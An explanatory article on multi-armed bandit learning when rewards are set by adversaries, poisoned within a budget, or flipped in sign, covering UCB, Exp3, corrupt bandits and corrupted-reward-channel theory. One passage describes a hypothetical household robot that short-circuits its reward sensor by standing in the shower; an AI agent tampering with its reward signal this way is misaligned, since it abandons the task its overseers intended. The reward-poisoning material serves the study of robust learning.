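# Bandit problems with adversarial or sign-flipped reward feedback

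## What is a bandit problem, and how can its rewards mislead?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options and finds out an option's reward only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and must decide which one to play each time. A doctor choosing treatments for a stream of patients faces a similar problem, as does a website choosing which headline to show each visitor. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1930s, mostly assuming that rewards are drawn from a fixed source and reported accurately. But an opponent may set the rewards, someone may tamper with the reports of them, or a bug may cause every success to be recorded as a failure and vice versa.

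### Arms, rounds and regret

The basic model has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and observes its reward, usually a number between 0 and 1, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock and can still look up how all the others did that day. In the simplest version, the stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner doesn't know, and each play of the arm yields an independent draw from it.

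An arm that nobody tries yields no information. So the learner has to spend some rounds on arms that look inferior, which is exploration, and each of those rounds is one it could have spent on the arm that looks best, which is exploitation. The standard measure of how well it strikes the balance is regret. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ_max for the highest of these means, and a_t for the arm the learner plays in round t. Then

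R(T) = T · μ_max − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ_max − μ(a), is the average reward lost by playing it once instead of the best arm. Regret is therefore also the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the number of plays. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The term is slightly misleading, because total regret can still grow.

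In a simple bandit problem, a player chooses between two arms each round. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is 0. The gap in expected reward is therefore 0.3 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, a player who always chose A would expect to earn 7,000. The expected regret is 1,500 for a player who picks an arm by tossing a fair coin each round, and 3,000 for one who always chooses B.

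### Two simple learners

Epsilon-greedy keeps the average observed reward of each arm. With a small probability ε it plays an arm at random, and otherwise it plays the arm with the highest average. If ε stays at 0.1, the learner keeps playing B in about one round in twenty even long after the averages show that B is worse, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to T. Slivkins shows that shrinking ε over time, roughly as t^(−1/3), reduces regret to T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Shrinking it faster, in proportion to 1/t, gives logarithmic regret, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that this requires a lower bound on the smallest gap, and that performance drops quickly when the bound is not tight. Designers usually don't know the gaps.

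UCB (upper confidence bound) adjusts how much it explores based on the results so far. It gives each arm a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus, and plays the arm with the highest score. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. With T at 10,000, the bonus is about 0.43 after 100 plays and about 0.14 after 1,000. An arm can score highly because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a decent reason to play it.

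With honest rewards, UCB's regret grows only like log T. The proof that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give runs as follows for arms A and B. For the learner to play B, at least one of these must be true:

- A's score has fallen below A's true mean of 0.7.
- B's average overshoots B's true mean of 0.4 by more than B's bonus.
- B has had so few plays that its bonus is still larger than half the gap, 0.15.

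The first two happen only through sampling error. Averages of independent draws stay close to the true mean, and the bonus is large enough that these errors account for only a constant number of rounds, however long the game lasts. The third stops being true once B has been played some multiple of ln T / Δ² times. Each of those plays loses Δ on average, so the total loss is of order ln T / Δ.

With the parameter that scales the bonus set to 3, the UCB bound on regret for A and B is about 187 over 10,000 rounds and about 279 over a million. Herbert Robbins and Tze Leung Lai proved in 1985 that any learner that does well on every set of arms must have regret of at least logarithmic order. For A and B, their lower bound is roughly 1.6 ln T for large T, compared with 20 ln T in the UCB guarantee, so the UCB bound grows at the right rate but its constant is loose.

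All of this leans on one premise, that an arm's observed average closes in on its true mean.

### From Robbins to the rigged casino

The first paper on the problem, by William R. Thompson in 1933, grew out of clinical trials. Robbins (1952) gave the general formulation in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Until then, statistical theory had dealt with experiments in which the experimenter fixes the samples before starting. Robbins attributed this partly to the mathematics and partly to the old habit of consulting a statistician, if at all, only after the experiment was over. A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir credits him with creating the field of sequential experimentation and bandits in those years. In 1985, Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds, but their result applied only in the limit of very long games. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed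 Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) then showed that simple, efficient rules achieve logarithmic regret at every finite length, for any rewards within a bounded range.

Meanwhile, game theorists had been studying the same problem in another form. In 1968, Alfredo Baños studied a player who repeats an unknown game and sees only his own payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that this is exactly a bandit problem against an opponent who reacts to the player's choices, though for a long time nobody recognised it as one.

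Computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) made no statistical assumptions about the payoffs and let an adversary with unlimited computing power set them anywhere within a bounded range. One motive was routing in communication networks, where delays don't follow any stable distribution. A deterministic learner does very badly against such an adversary, which can work out which arm the learner will play next, put a low payoff there and put high ones everywhere else. With two arms and payoffs of 0 and 1, the learner earns nothing, while one of the arms must have offered a 1 in at least half the rounds. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on the results so far. The paper's randomised algorithm, Exp3, keeps expected regret over T rounds to about T^(2/3) against any adversary.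 The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), improved this to about √T.

The 2002 paper argues that its regret bound grows as √T, much faster than log T, because of the type of guarantee it gives and not because of the adversary. Lai and Robbins fix the arms first and then let T grow. A guarantee that holds for each T separately must also cover arms whose gap in average payoff is very small for that T. If the gap is around 1/√T, T rounds are too few to tell the arms apart reliably, and regret of order √T is unavoidable even when the payoffs are drawn at random, with no adversary.

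### What inversion does to a good learner

In the rigged casino, the machines pay out what they display, but a learner's observed reward can also differ from the true reward. The true reward is the payoff that matters to the learner or its designer, and the observed reward is the number the learner receives. Suppose a bug flips the observed reward, so that every 1 arrives as a 0 and every 0 as a 1. Arm A, which truly pays off with probability 0.7, now appears to pay off with probability 0.3, while arm B appears to pay off with probability 0.6.

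The apparent gap is still 0.3 but has the wrong sign, so the learning problem is no harder than before. UCB settles on B about as fast as it would have settled on A, and from then on it loses 0.3 a round. The bound of 187 over 10,000 rounds still holds, but it now limits the apparent regret. The learner therefore plays A no more than about 624 times on average, and its true regret is at least 2,800, compared with 1,500 for choosing between the arms by coin toss.

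With two fully inverted arms, each play of A adds 0.3 to the apparent regret and each play of B adds 0.3 to the true regret. The two regrets always sum to 0.3T after T plays, so the lower the learner's apparent regret, the higher its true regret.

Ma and Zhou (2023) state the general principle in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*. If someone replaces the table of losses that the learner's feedback is drawn from, the learner behaves exactly as it would if the replacement table were the real one. Its regret guarantee is still valid, but it applies to the replacement losses instead of the true ones.

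### Four situations that are easy to confuse

"Adversarial" and "corrupted" feedback cover several different set-ups, and a guarantee for one can be worthless in another.

| Situation | What the learner sees | What it is judged on |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent chooses the true rewards | The true reward of the arm it played | Its total, against the best single arm on the same sequence of rewards |
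| An adversary falsifies the reports within a budget C | The true reward plus a change, where all the changes together come to at most C | The true mean rewards of the arms it played |
| Reports arrive inverted, at random or throughout | The true reward or its opposite, with no sign of which | The true mean rewards of the arms it played |
| Another player sets the payoffs for its own ends | Its own true payoff, which depends on both players' moves | What it earned, against what a different way of playing would have earned once the other player had responded |

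The first two are confused most often because the literature describes an adversary in both. Ma and Zhou call the one who sets the true losses the "environmental adversary" and the one who alters the learner's observations the "attacker". Randomising protects a learner against the environmental adversary but not, by itself, against an attacker, because a learner that can adapt to any sequence of rewards will also adapt to a false one.

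Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) define the budgeted case in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*. In each round, the environment produces a true reward and the attacker adds a perturbation c(t). The sum of the absolute values |c(t)| over all rounds may not exceed C, and turning one reported success into a failure uses 1 unit of this budget. Corruption bounds give fairly sharp limits on the damage possible with a given C. An attacker may not want the learner to lose, though. In an example from Ma and Zhou, two products attract equally many clicks, and the seller of one wants the recommender system to show his every time. If he succeeds, the site loses no clicks, so its regret is zero even though the attack worked.

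Rewards can be inverted without a corruption budget, and often nobody does it deliberately. Suppose each report flips independently with probability p. An arm with true mean μ then has an observed mean of p + (1 − 2p)μ, so every gap between arms is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.1, the observed means of A and B are 0.66 and 0.42. Their order is unchanged, but the learner needs a little over 50% more plays to detect it, because the number required scales as one over the squared gap. At p = 0.5 both observed means are 0.5 and the reports are useless. Above that the order reverses. Full inversion changes every report by a whole unit, for a total of T, so results that assume a budget much smaller than T don't apply. But the rule is fixed, so anyone who knew about it could recover each true reward by subtracting the report from 1.

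In the fourth situation, nobody falsifies anything. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark that a casino owner has no interest in setting every payoff to zero, because then no gamblers would come. The owner wants profit and doesn't care about the gambler's regret. Regret is a poor measure here because it compares the learner's earnings with what some fixed arm would have earned on the payoffs that actually occurred. An opponent who reacts to the learner would have set different payoffs if the learner had played that arm throughout, a limitation that Auer and colleagues conceded in 1995.

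A learner can have no regret and still earn much less than it could have. Suppose the other player sets each round's rewards according to the learner's previous choice. If the learner played A, the rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. If it played B, they are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. A learner that plays B every time has no regret, because B's reward is always higher than A's in the same round. But it earns 0.2 a round, while playing A every time would earn 0.6.

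The same feedback can be a true reward or a false report, depending on what the system's owner counts as the reward. Suppose bots click on an advertisement. If the site is paid per click, the clicks are true rewards from a self-interested party, but if the site wants interested readers, they are false reports.

### Weak and strong adversaries

Adversaries who falsify reports also differ in when they act. A weak adversary chooses its changes for each round before seeing which arm the learner picks, while a strong adversary chooses after seeing both the arm and the true reward. Xu and colleagues consider the strong adversary more realistic because a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before leaving false feedback on it. They also assume that the adversary knows the learner's algorithm. They add that a learner robust to strong attacks can be used to build one robust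 to weak attacks.

Suppose the adversary wants the learner to abandon arm A. A strong adversary can wait until the learner plays A and wins, then report a reward of 0. This changes the reward by 0.7 per play of A on average, and no change is needed when the learner plays B. A weak adversary has to commit to a false report for A before the learner chooses an arm. If the learner chooses at random, many of those false reports go unused because the learner plays B.

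The handicap of not seeing the learner's choice in advance mostly disappears against UCB. The rewards UCB has seen determine its next choice, so an adversary who knows the algorithm and has watched the same rewards can compute that choice before the learner makes it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make a similar point about opponents who set the true rewards. Such an opponent is called oblivious if it ignores the learner's past choices and non-oblivious if it adapts to them. The distinction matters only if the learner randomises, because an opponent can simulate a deterministic learner from start to finish and write down a bad sequence of rewards before the first round.

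## Can a learner tell that its rewards have been inverted?

A learner can't tell from its reward reports alone whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong, however many it collects. It needs some outside information, though often very little. If it knows how often the reports are wrong, it can correct for the errors, even when most of the reports are wrong.

### Random flips at a known rate

Take rewards that are either 0 or 1, and let each report go wrong at random. Two rates describe the reporting. The true-positive rate, q1, is the chance that a success arrives as a success. The false-positive rate, q0, is the chance that a failure arrives as a success. An arm with true mean μ succeeds with probability μ and fails with probability 1 − μ, so its observed mean is

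q1 · μ + q0 · (1 − μ) = q0 + (q1 − q0) · μ.

The difference q1 − q0 is the polarity J, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 when every report is accurate, 0 when the reports are independent of the rewards, and −1 when every report is inverted. An arm's observed mean is the false-positive rate plus J times its true mean. If two arms have the same error rates, the observed gap between their means is J times the true gap, because the false-positive rate cancels.

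Suppose 20% of reports flip, successes and failures alike. Then q1 is 0.8, q0 is 0.2 and J is 0.6. Arm A, with a true mean of 0.7, has an observed mean of 0.62, and arm B, with a true mean of 0.4, has an observed mean of 0.44. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many plays (1/0.6²) to detect it. The lower bound on regret for these two arms rises by a similar factor, from about 1.6 ln T to about 4.5 ln T.

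The two error rates needn't be equal. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, give the example of an advertising system that receives a message when a user clicks and nothing otherwise. If no message arrives, the user may not have liked the advertisement, or the network may have lost the message. If the network loses 30% of click messages and there are no false ones, q1 is 0.7, q0 is 0 and J is 0.7. The observed means of A and B are then 0.49 and 0.28, and the learner needs about twice as many plays as with accurate reports.

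### Flips that protect privacy

Gajane and colleagues were mainly interested in flips that people introduce on purpose. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask survey questions about sensitive behaviour. The respondent uses a coin toss or another random method to decide how to answer. The interviewer never sees the result, so no single answer reveals the respondent's behaviour. A user's device could similarly flip each rating with a fixed probability before sending it to a recommender system.

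Local differential privacy, the usual measure of this protection, requires that no report be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. A 20% flip rate makes a reported success four times as likely after a true success as after a failure, so ε is ln 4, or about 1.39. The most informative scheme within this limit has J = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, the device flips about 27% of ratings, and the learner needs about 4.7 times as many plays as it would without flips. For small ε, J is roughly ε/2, so halving ε quadruples the number of plays needed, and at ε = 0 the reports carry no information.

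Gajane and colleagues study what they call corrupt bandits, where the learner knows the formula that turns each arm's true mean into its observed mean. They prove a lower bound on regret and give two algorithms whose regret matches it in long games. With random flips, each inferior arm adds regret of order ln T / (Δ · J²), where Δ is the arm's true gap.

A simpler algorithm, UCB-CF, adapts ordinary UCB. It adds the usual bonus to an arm's observed average, then converts the result to the scale of true rewards by subtracting q0 and dividing by J. When J is negative, a low observed mean implies a high true mean, so the algorithm subtracts the bonus before converting. Either way, the score is the highest true mean that is plausible given the reports.

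A known negative J therefore does no harm. If 80% of reports flip, J is −0.6, and A and B have reported means of 0.38 and 0.56. Ordinary UCB then settles on B, while UCB-CF settles on A about as fast as it would with 20% flips, because its guarantee depends on J only through J². A designer could also flip every report, which turns an 80% error rate into a 20% one.

Correcting each report separately and passing the results to an ordinary bandit algorithm works less well. If 20% of reports are flipped, a reported 0 becomes −1/3 and a reported 1 becomes 4/3. These corrected rewards have the right average, but they are more spread out than the true rewards, and the ordinary algorithm doesn't account for the extra spread. Gajane and colleagues tried this and found that it had higher regret than algorithms designed for the flips.

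Their experiment also shows that an ordinary learner can favor worse arms even when J is positive on every arm. One of the ten arms had a true mean of 0.9, and the other nine had 0.8. Reports were flipped 40% of the time on the best arm and 10% of the time on the others, so the best arm had a reported mean of 0.58, while the others had 0.74. A learner that treats these reports as the true rewards will prefer the worse arms, although the reports on each arm are right more often than not. The algorithms that knew the flip rates did better, and their advantage grew over the 100,000 rounds.

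### Two worlds with the same reports

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows J. Suppose it knows that the reports are either all accurate or all inverted, but not which. Here are two worlds it might be in:

| | True mean of A | True mean of B | Reports | Observed mean of A | Observed mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest world | 0.7 | 0.4 | Accurate | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Inverted world | 0.3 | 0.6 | Inverted | 0.7 | 0.4 |

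Each report is 0 or 1, so an arm's observed mean determines the distribution of its reports. The learner picks its next arm using past reports and, if it randomises, some random numbers. The reports and random numbers have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner's choices do too. Let N be the expected number of times it plays A over T rounds.

In the honest world, each play of B adds 0.3 to the regret, so the expected regret is 0.3(T − N). In the inverted world, each play of A adds 0.3, so the expected regret is 0.3N. The two sum to 0.3T for any N, so at least one of them is 0.15T or more.

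Over 10,000 rounds, that is a regret of at least 1,500 in one of the two worlds. Choosing by coin toss gives a regret of 1,500 in both, so no algorithm has a better worst case than the coin, even with more rounds or more computing power.

The same argument works for partial flips. True means of 0.7 and 0.4 with 20% flips give observed means of 0.62 and 0.44, and so do true means of 0.3 and 0.6 with 80% flips. Replacing every true mean μ by 1 − μ and J by −J always leaves the reports unchanged. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) likewise points out that, for learners whose feedback can be anything from a click to a brain scan, every environment has a counterpart with opposite rewards and identical feedback.

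This result concerns the worst case, and a designer may have good reason to think inversion unlikely. If the chance of the inverted world is 10%, a learner that trusts its reports has an average regret of about 0.03T, far below that of choosing by coin flip. But the designer must base the 10% estimate on something other than the reports, because any given sequence of reports is as likely in the inverted world as in the honest one. A learner that begins with 90% confidence in the honest world therefore still has 90% confidence after a million rounds.

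### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a broader version of this result. They consider an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each one. A bandit problem is the special case in which the agent can go straight to any state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- True rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid between 0 and 1, and any assignment of them to states is possible.
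- Corruption can be any rule that turns a state's true reward into an observed one, and the rule can differ from state to state.
- The agent knows nothing else about how true and observed rewards are related.

Regret here means how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment. Under these assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

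"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A person can see that the reading is false, but the robot cannot rule out that the shower really is that good and that the reward it observes for baking cakes is the false one.

The proof, in the longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are inverted, so a state worth r in the first is worth 1 − r in the second. The corruption rule also changes, so that the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. Its two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals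 that any agent could earn, so at least one regret must be at least half of that difference.

The assumptions allow many kinds of corruption, but the proof uses only complete inversion. If a designer could rule out all the others, each world would still have its mirror image and the bound would still hold.

Everitt and colleagues then make a more optimistic assumption, that at most q states are corrupt and the rest are accurate. This excludes complete inversion whenever q is less than the number of states. They consider two natural agents, one that maximises observed reward and one that uses observed rewards to estimate true reward and maximises that estimate. Even with only two corrupt states allowed, both agents have close to the maximum possible regret in some environments. Each agent prefers some state because of its observed reward, and in one of the possible worlds that state is corrupt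 and worth nothing. Choosing at random among many high-scoring states, which is called quantilisation, reduces this risk but doesn't identify the corrupt states.

### Knowing that random behaviour scores badly

A learner can work out the sign of its rewards if it knows roughly how well some simple behaviour should do. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that never observes a reward. It sees a situation, takes an action and gets feedback whose meaning it doesn't know. For instance, a smart speaker might have to learn how a particular user expresses pleasure and annoyance while also learning which responses the user wants.

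The learner has to find a policy and a decoder together. The policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the decoder converts each piece of feedback into a guess between 0 and 1 at the hidden reward. The first two assumptions are that the feedback contains information about the reward and that, given the reward, it doesn't depend on the situation or the action. Each decoder therefore has its own polarity, which is its average output after successes minus its average output after failures.

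The method looks for the policy and decoder that make the policy's decoded score exceed the score of random behaviour by as much as possible. Xie and colleagues show that this excess is equal to

(success rate of the policy − success rate of random behaviour) × J.

The product is positive for a good policy with an accurate decoder, because both factors are positive, but also for a terrible policy with an inverted decoder, because both are negative. The third assumption, that random behaviour usually fails, lets the method distinguish the two solutions. If one of ten answers is right, random behaviour succeeds 10% of the time, so a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9, while an always-wrong policy with a fully inverted decoder scores 0.1. With two possible answers, random behaviour succeeds half the time, so both solutions score 0.5 and the method can't choose between them.

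In one experiment, a learner predicted which digit a handwritten image showed. Its feedback was a picture of a 1 if it was right and a picture of a 0 if it was wrong, but it was not told which picture meant success. After 60,000 examples, it identified 82.2% of digits correctly, averaged over 16 trials. In this rather clean setting, that was 3.4 percentage points below the 85.6% reached by a learner that received the actual rewards. A learner trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%.

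Sorting the feedback into groups would also have solved that task, but it doesn't work in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten environments, one for each digit. In environment 7, a right answer produces a picture of a 7, and a wrong answer produces a picture of any other digit with equal probability. Under random guessing, all ten environments produce every digit equally often, so a learner that only sorts the pictures must interpret them the same way in all ten. In at least one environment, that interpretation leads to a policy that is never right. To find out what a 7 means, a learner has to look at which actions produce 7s in which situations.

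Xie and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that feedback be independent of the action. A brain scan taken while someone looks at a number, for example, will reflect both the number and the person's reaction to it. They show that the learner can still separate successes from failures for each action, but can't tell which group is which. To fix the sign, they assume that for each action there is a reference policy whose success rate with that action is well above or well below one half, and that the direction is known. A policy known only to either always succeed or always fail therefore can't serve as a reference.

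With arms A and B, the learner could tell whether its rewards were inverted just by knowing whether A's true success rate is above one half. If it is, an observed mean of 0.7 must come from accurate reports, because inverted reports would have put the mean below one half.

Feedback from people and sensors often violates these methods' assumptions. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) note that noise can make feedback after successes hard to distinguish from feedback after failures, and that noise linked to the situation or action breaks the independence assumption. They train the decoder with an objective built from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and report better results than the original method when feedback is noisy. But mutual information stays the same if the labels "success"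 and "failure" are swapped, so their objective gives a decoder and its inverted version the same score and can't determine the reward's sign without another assumption.

### Comparing reports from different places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If standing in the shower damages the agent's reward sensor, every reading of the shower's reward comes from a damaged sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

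They illustrate the benefit with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Suppose that from each state the agent observes that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would be corrupt, so both values must be right. Without decoupling, the agent would observe each state's value only while in that state. It could then rule out only one of the four possibilities, that state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0.

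An agent's average regret provably goes to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With 2q + 1 observations, at most q are false, so the majority is right. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward. This assumption fits a broken sensor better than a supervisor with mistaken opinions.

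Agreement between reports is only evidence of accuracy if their errors have different causes. If three laboratories test the same blood samples, comparing their results can expose a faulty one. But if all three use a kit with its positive and negative labels swapped, they will agree and all be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without an assumption like the cap on corrupt states, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

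### Checking a few rounds against the truth

The most direct way to detect inverted rewards is to find out the true reward in a few rounds and compare it with the reported one. For example, a doctor whose records show that a treatment failed could phone the patient to check. If the reports are either all accurate or all inverted, one comparison is enough to tell which.

If the flip rate could be either 20% or 80%, a single check will mislead the learner a fifth of the time. The learner can instead make n checks and conclude that the rate is 80% if more than half show a mismatch. It will be wrong only if the share of mismatches is at least 0.3 away from its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, the probability of that is at most exp(−2n × 0.3²), or exp(−0.18n), which falls below 5% at n = 17.

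Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of checks needed here. An exact calculation gives an error rate of about 0.3% with 17 checks, and 7 checks are enough to bring it below 5%. The general formula for an error rate δ is 2 ln(1/δ)/J² checks, so the number of checks grows as 1/J², as does the number of plays. If the flip rate is either 45% or 55%, J is 0.1 or −0.1, and the formula gives 600 checks for a 5% error rate.

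A fixed error rate isn't good enough for a long game, because a learner that gets the sign wrong loses 0.3 in nearly every round. Over 10,000 rounds, a 5% chance of this error means an average loss of 150, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Lowering the error rate to 1/T avoids the problem. For 10,000 rounds and flip rates of 20% or 80%, this takes 52 checks and limits the total expected loss from getting the sign wrong to at most 0.3. A number of checks that grows only as ln T is therefore enough to avoid the two-worlds result.

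These figures hold only if the flips are random and independent, with the same probability in every round. If each arm has its own polarity, each needs its own checks. Checks made in the first hundred rounds won't catch a bug that appears in round 5,000. An adversary who knows which rounds will be checked can leave those reports alone and falsify the rest.

### Inverted actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) includes an experiment called the Inverting Bandit, in which the rewards are accurate but the learner's choices are inverted. The three arms pay fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The learner submits a probability for each arm, and the environment then plays an arm at random, with chances proportional to exp(−3 × the submitted probability), so the more strongly the learner favours an arm, the less likely the environment is to play it. A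 learner that submits equal probabilities earns 0 on average.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times. The table gives the average probabilities each one submitted at the end of training and the average reward these probabilities earn.

| Algorithm | Arm paying 1 | Arm paying 0 | Arm paying −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
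| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Evolution strategy (UH-CMA-ES) | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Q-learning and Sarsa correctly estimate the reward each arm gives when it is actually played. They then put all their probability on the best arm, so the environment plays it only about 2% of the time. Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning converges, it converges to the policy that would be best if nothing altered its choices. REINFORCE, which directly adjusts the submitted probabilities after each reward, did even worse, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

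The evolution strategy tries out complete sets of probabilities and moves towards those that earn more, rather than estimating the value of individual arms, so it can learn that favouring the worst arm increases its reward. It earns close to the maximum of about 0.58. Putting all the probability on the worst arm would earn only 0.46, because the environment would then play the middle arm as often as the best one.

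The evolution strategy succeeded because it observed the true rewards. If the rewards had been inverted instead of the actions, it would have searched just as effectively for the policy with the lowest true reward.

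## How can a learner do well when an adversary sets the rewards?

Even when an adversary sets low rewards, a learner can earn nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned on the same rewards. To do this, it has to choose arms at random, shifting probability towards those that have done well. This works for any sequence of rewards, but the guarantee is much less useful when the adversary reacts to the learner's choices.

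### Why the learner has to be unpredictable

With two arms, an adversary that can predict UCB's next choice can put a reward of 0 on that arm and 1 on the other, so UCB earns nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one arm must offer a total reward of 5,000 or more. The adversary can do this to any deterministic learner, forcing regret of at least T/2 over T rounds.

A learner that picks an arm by tossing a fair coin would earn about 5,000 here, because the adversary has to place the 1 before the coin lands. But this learner ignores past rewards, so it would still earn only about 5,000 of a possible 10,000 if arm A gave 1 in every round and arm B gave 0. A good learner has to shift towards the arm that has given more reward without letting the adversary predict its next choice.

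### Exp3 step by step

Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", does both. The version in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. It keeps a running total of estimated losses L(a) for each arm a, starting at 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Give each arm the weight exp(−η · L(a)), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
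2. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get the arm's probability p(a), and draw an arm at random with these probabilities.
3. Observe the reward of that arm, subtract it from 1 to get the loss, and divide the loss by p(a).
4. Add the result to that arm's total. The other totals stay the same.

The division in step 3, called importance weighting, corrects for how rarely the learner plays an arm. Suppose Exp3 plays arm A with probability 0.1 and A's loss this round is 0.6. The estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so on average it equals the true loss. Without the division, an arm would appear to have a low total loss just because the learner had hardly played it.

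The following three rounds use η = 0.5 to make the changes easy to see. In a long game, η would be far smaller.

| Round | Chance of A | Chance of B | Arm played | Reward | Estimated loss | New total for A | New total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0 | 1/0.50 = 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | B | 0 | 1/0.73 = 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | A | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

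After round 1, A has weight exp(−1), or 0.37, and B has weight 1, so A's probability falls to 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. B's failure in round 2 adds less to its total than A's failure did, because B was the more likely choice. In round 3 A succeeds, so its loss is 0 and the probabilities stay the same for round 4. In this version, an arm becomes more likely only when another arm fails.

Over many rounds, Exp3 rarely plays an arm whose total past reward is clearly lower than the best arm's. This makes it a mean-based learner and lets a self-interested opponent exploit it.

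Importance weighting also makes the learner vulnerable to falsified rewards. If Exp3 plays an arm with probability 0.01, changing its reported reward by 1 moves the estimate by 100. An adversary that must commit to its changes before the draw gains nothing from this on average, because the large weight rarely applies. An adversary that sees the draw can wait until the rare arm is played and use its whole corruption budget then.

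Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, address this problem for linear bandits, where d numbers describe each arm and the reward is a linear function of them. Their estimates don't rely on dividing by the probability. Up to logarithmic factors, their regret bound is √(dT ln K) + dC, where C is the corruption budget. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, so corruption no longer increases the part that grows with T.

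### Why the regret is of order √T

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at K. Its final value is at least exp(−η · L(a)) for any arm a, because that is arm a's own weight. In each round, W shrinks by a factor that depends on the estimated losses. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds when x is not negative, limits that factor. Comparing the start with the end gives, for every arm a,

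learner's total loss − L(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) · S,

where S adds up p × (estimated loss)² over all arms and rounds.

On average, L(a) is arm a's true total loss, so the left side becomes the regret against arm a. An arm with loss ℓ has an average squared estimate of ℓ²/p, which is huge when p is small. But S multiplies it by p, leaving ℓ², which is at most 1. Each round therefore adds at most K to S on average, and

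regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A small η makes the learner slow to leave its initial uniform probabilities, and a large one makes it overreact to noisy estimates. The regret bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), where it equals √(2TK ln K).

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0083, so a failure of A in round 1 lowers its probability only from 50% to 49.6%. The two terms of the bound are about 83 each and add up to about 167. If the better arm's rewards total 5,000, Exp3 earns at least 4,833 on average, while UCB might earn nothing.

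No learner can improve much on Exp3's bound, because some gaps between arms are too small to detect in T rounds. With K arms, the learner has only T/K rounds per arm on average, so it can miss a gap of about √(K/T) and lose about √(TK) in total reward. Exp3's bound is larger than this by a factor of about √(ln K).

Zimmert and Seldin (2018) remove that factor with a different algorithm, *Tsallis-INF*. The leading term of their bound is 2√(TK), which they say is within a factor of 15 of the proven minimum. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that minimum is at least about 19.

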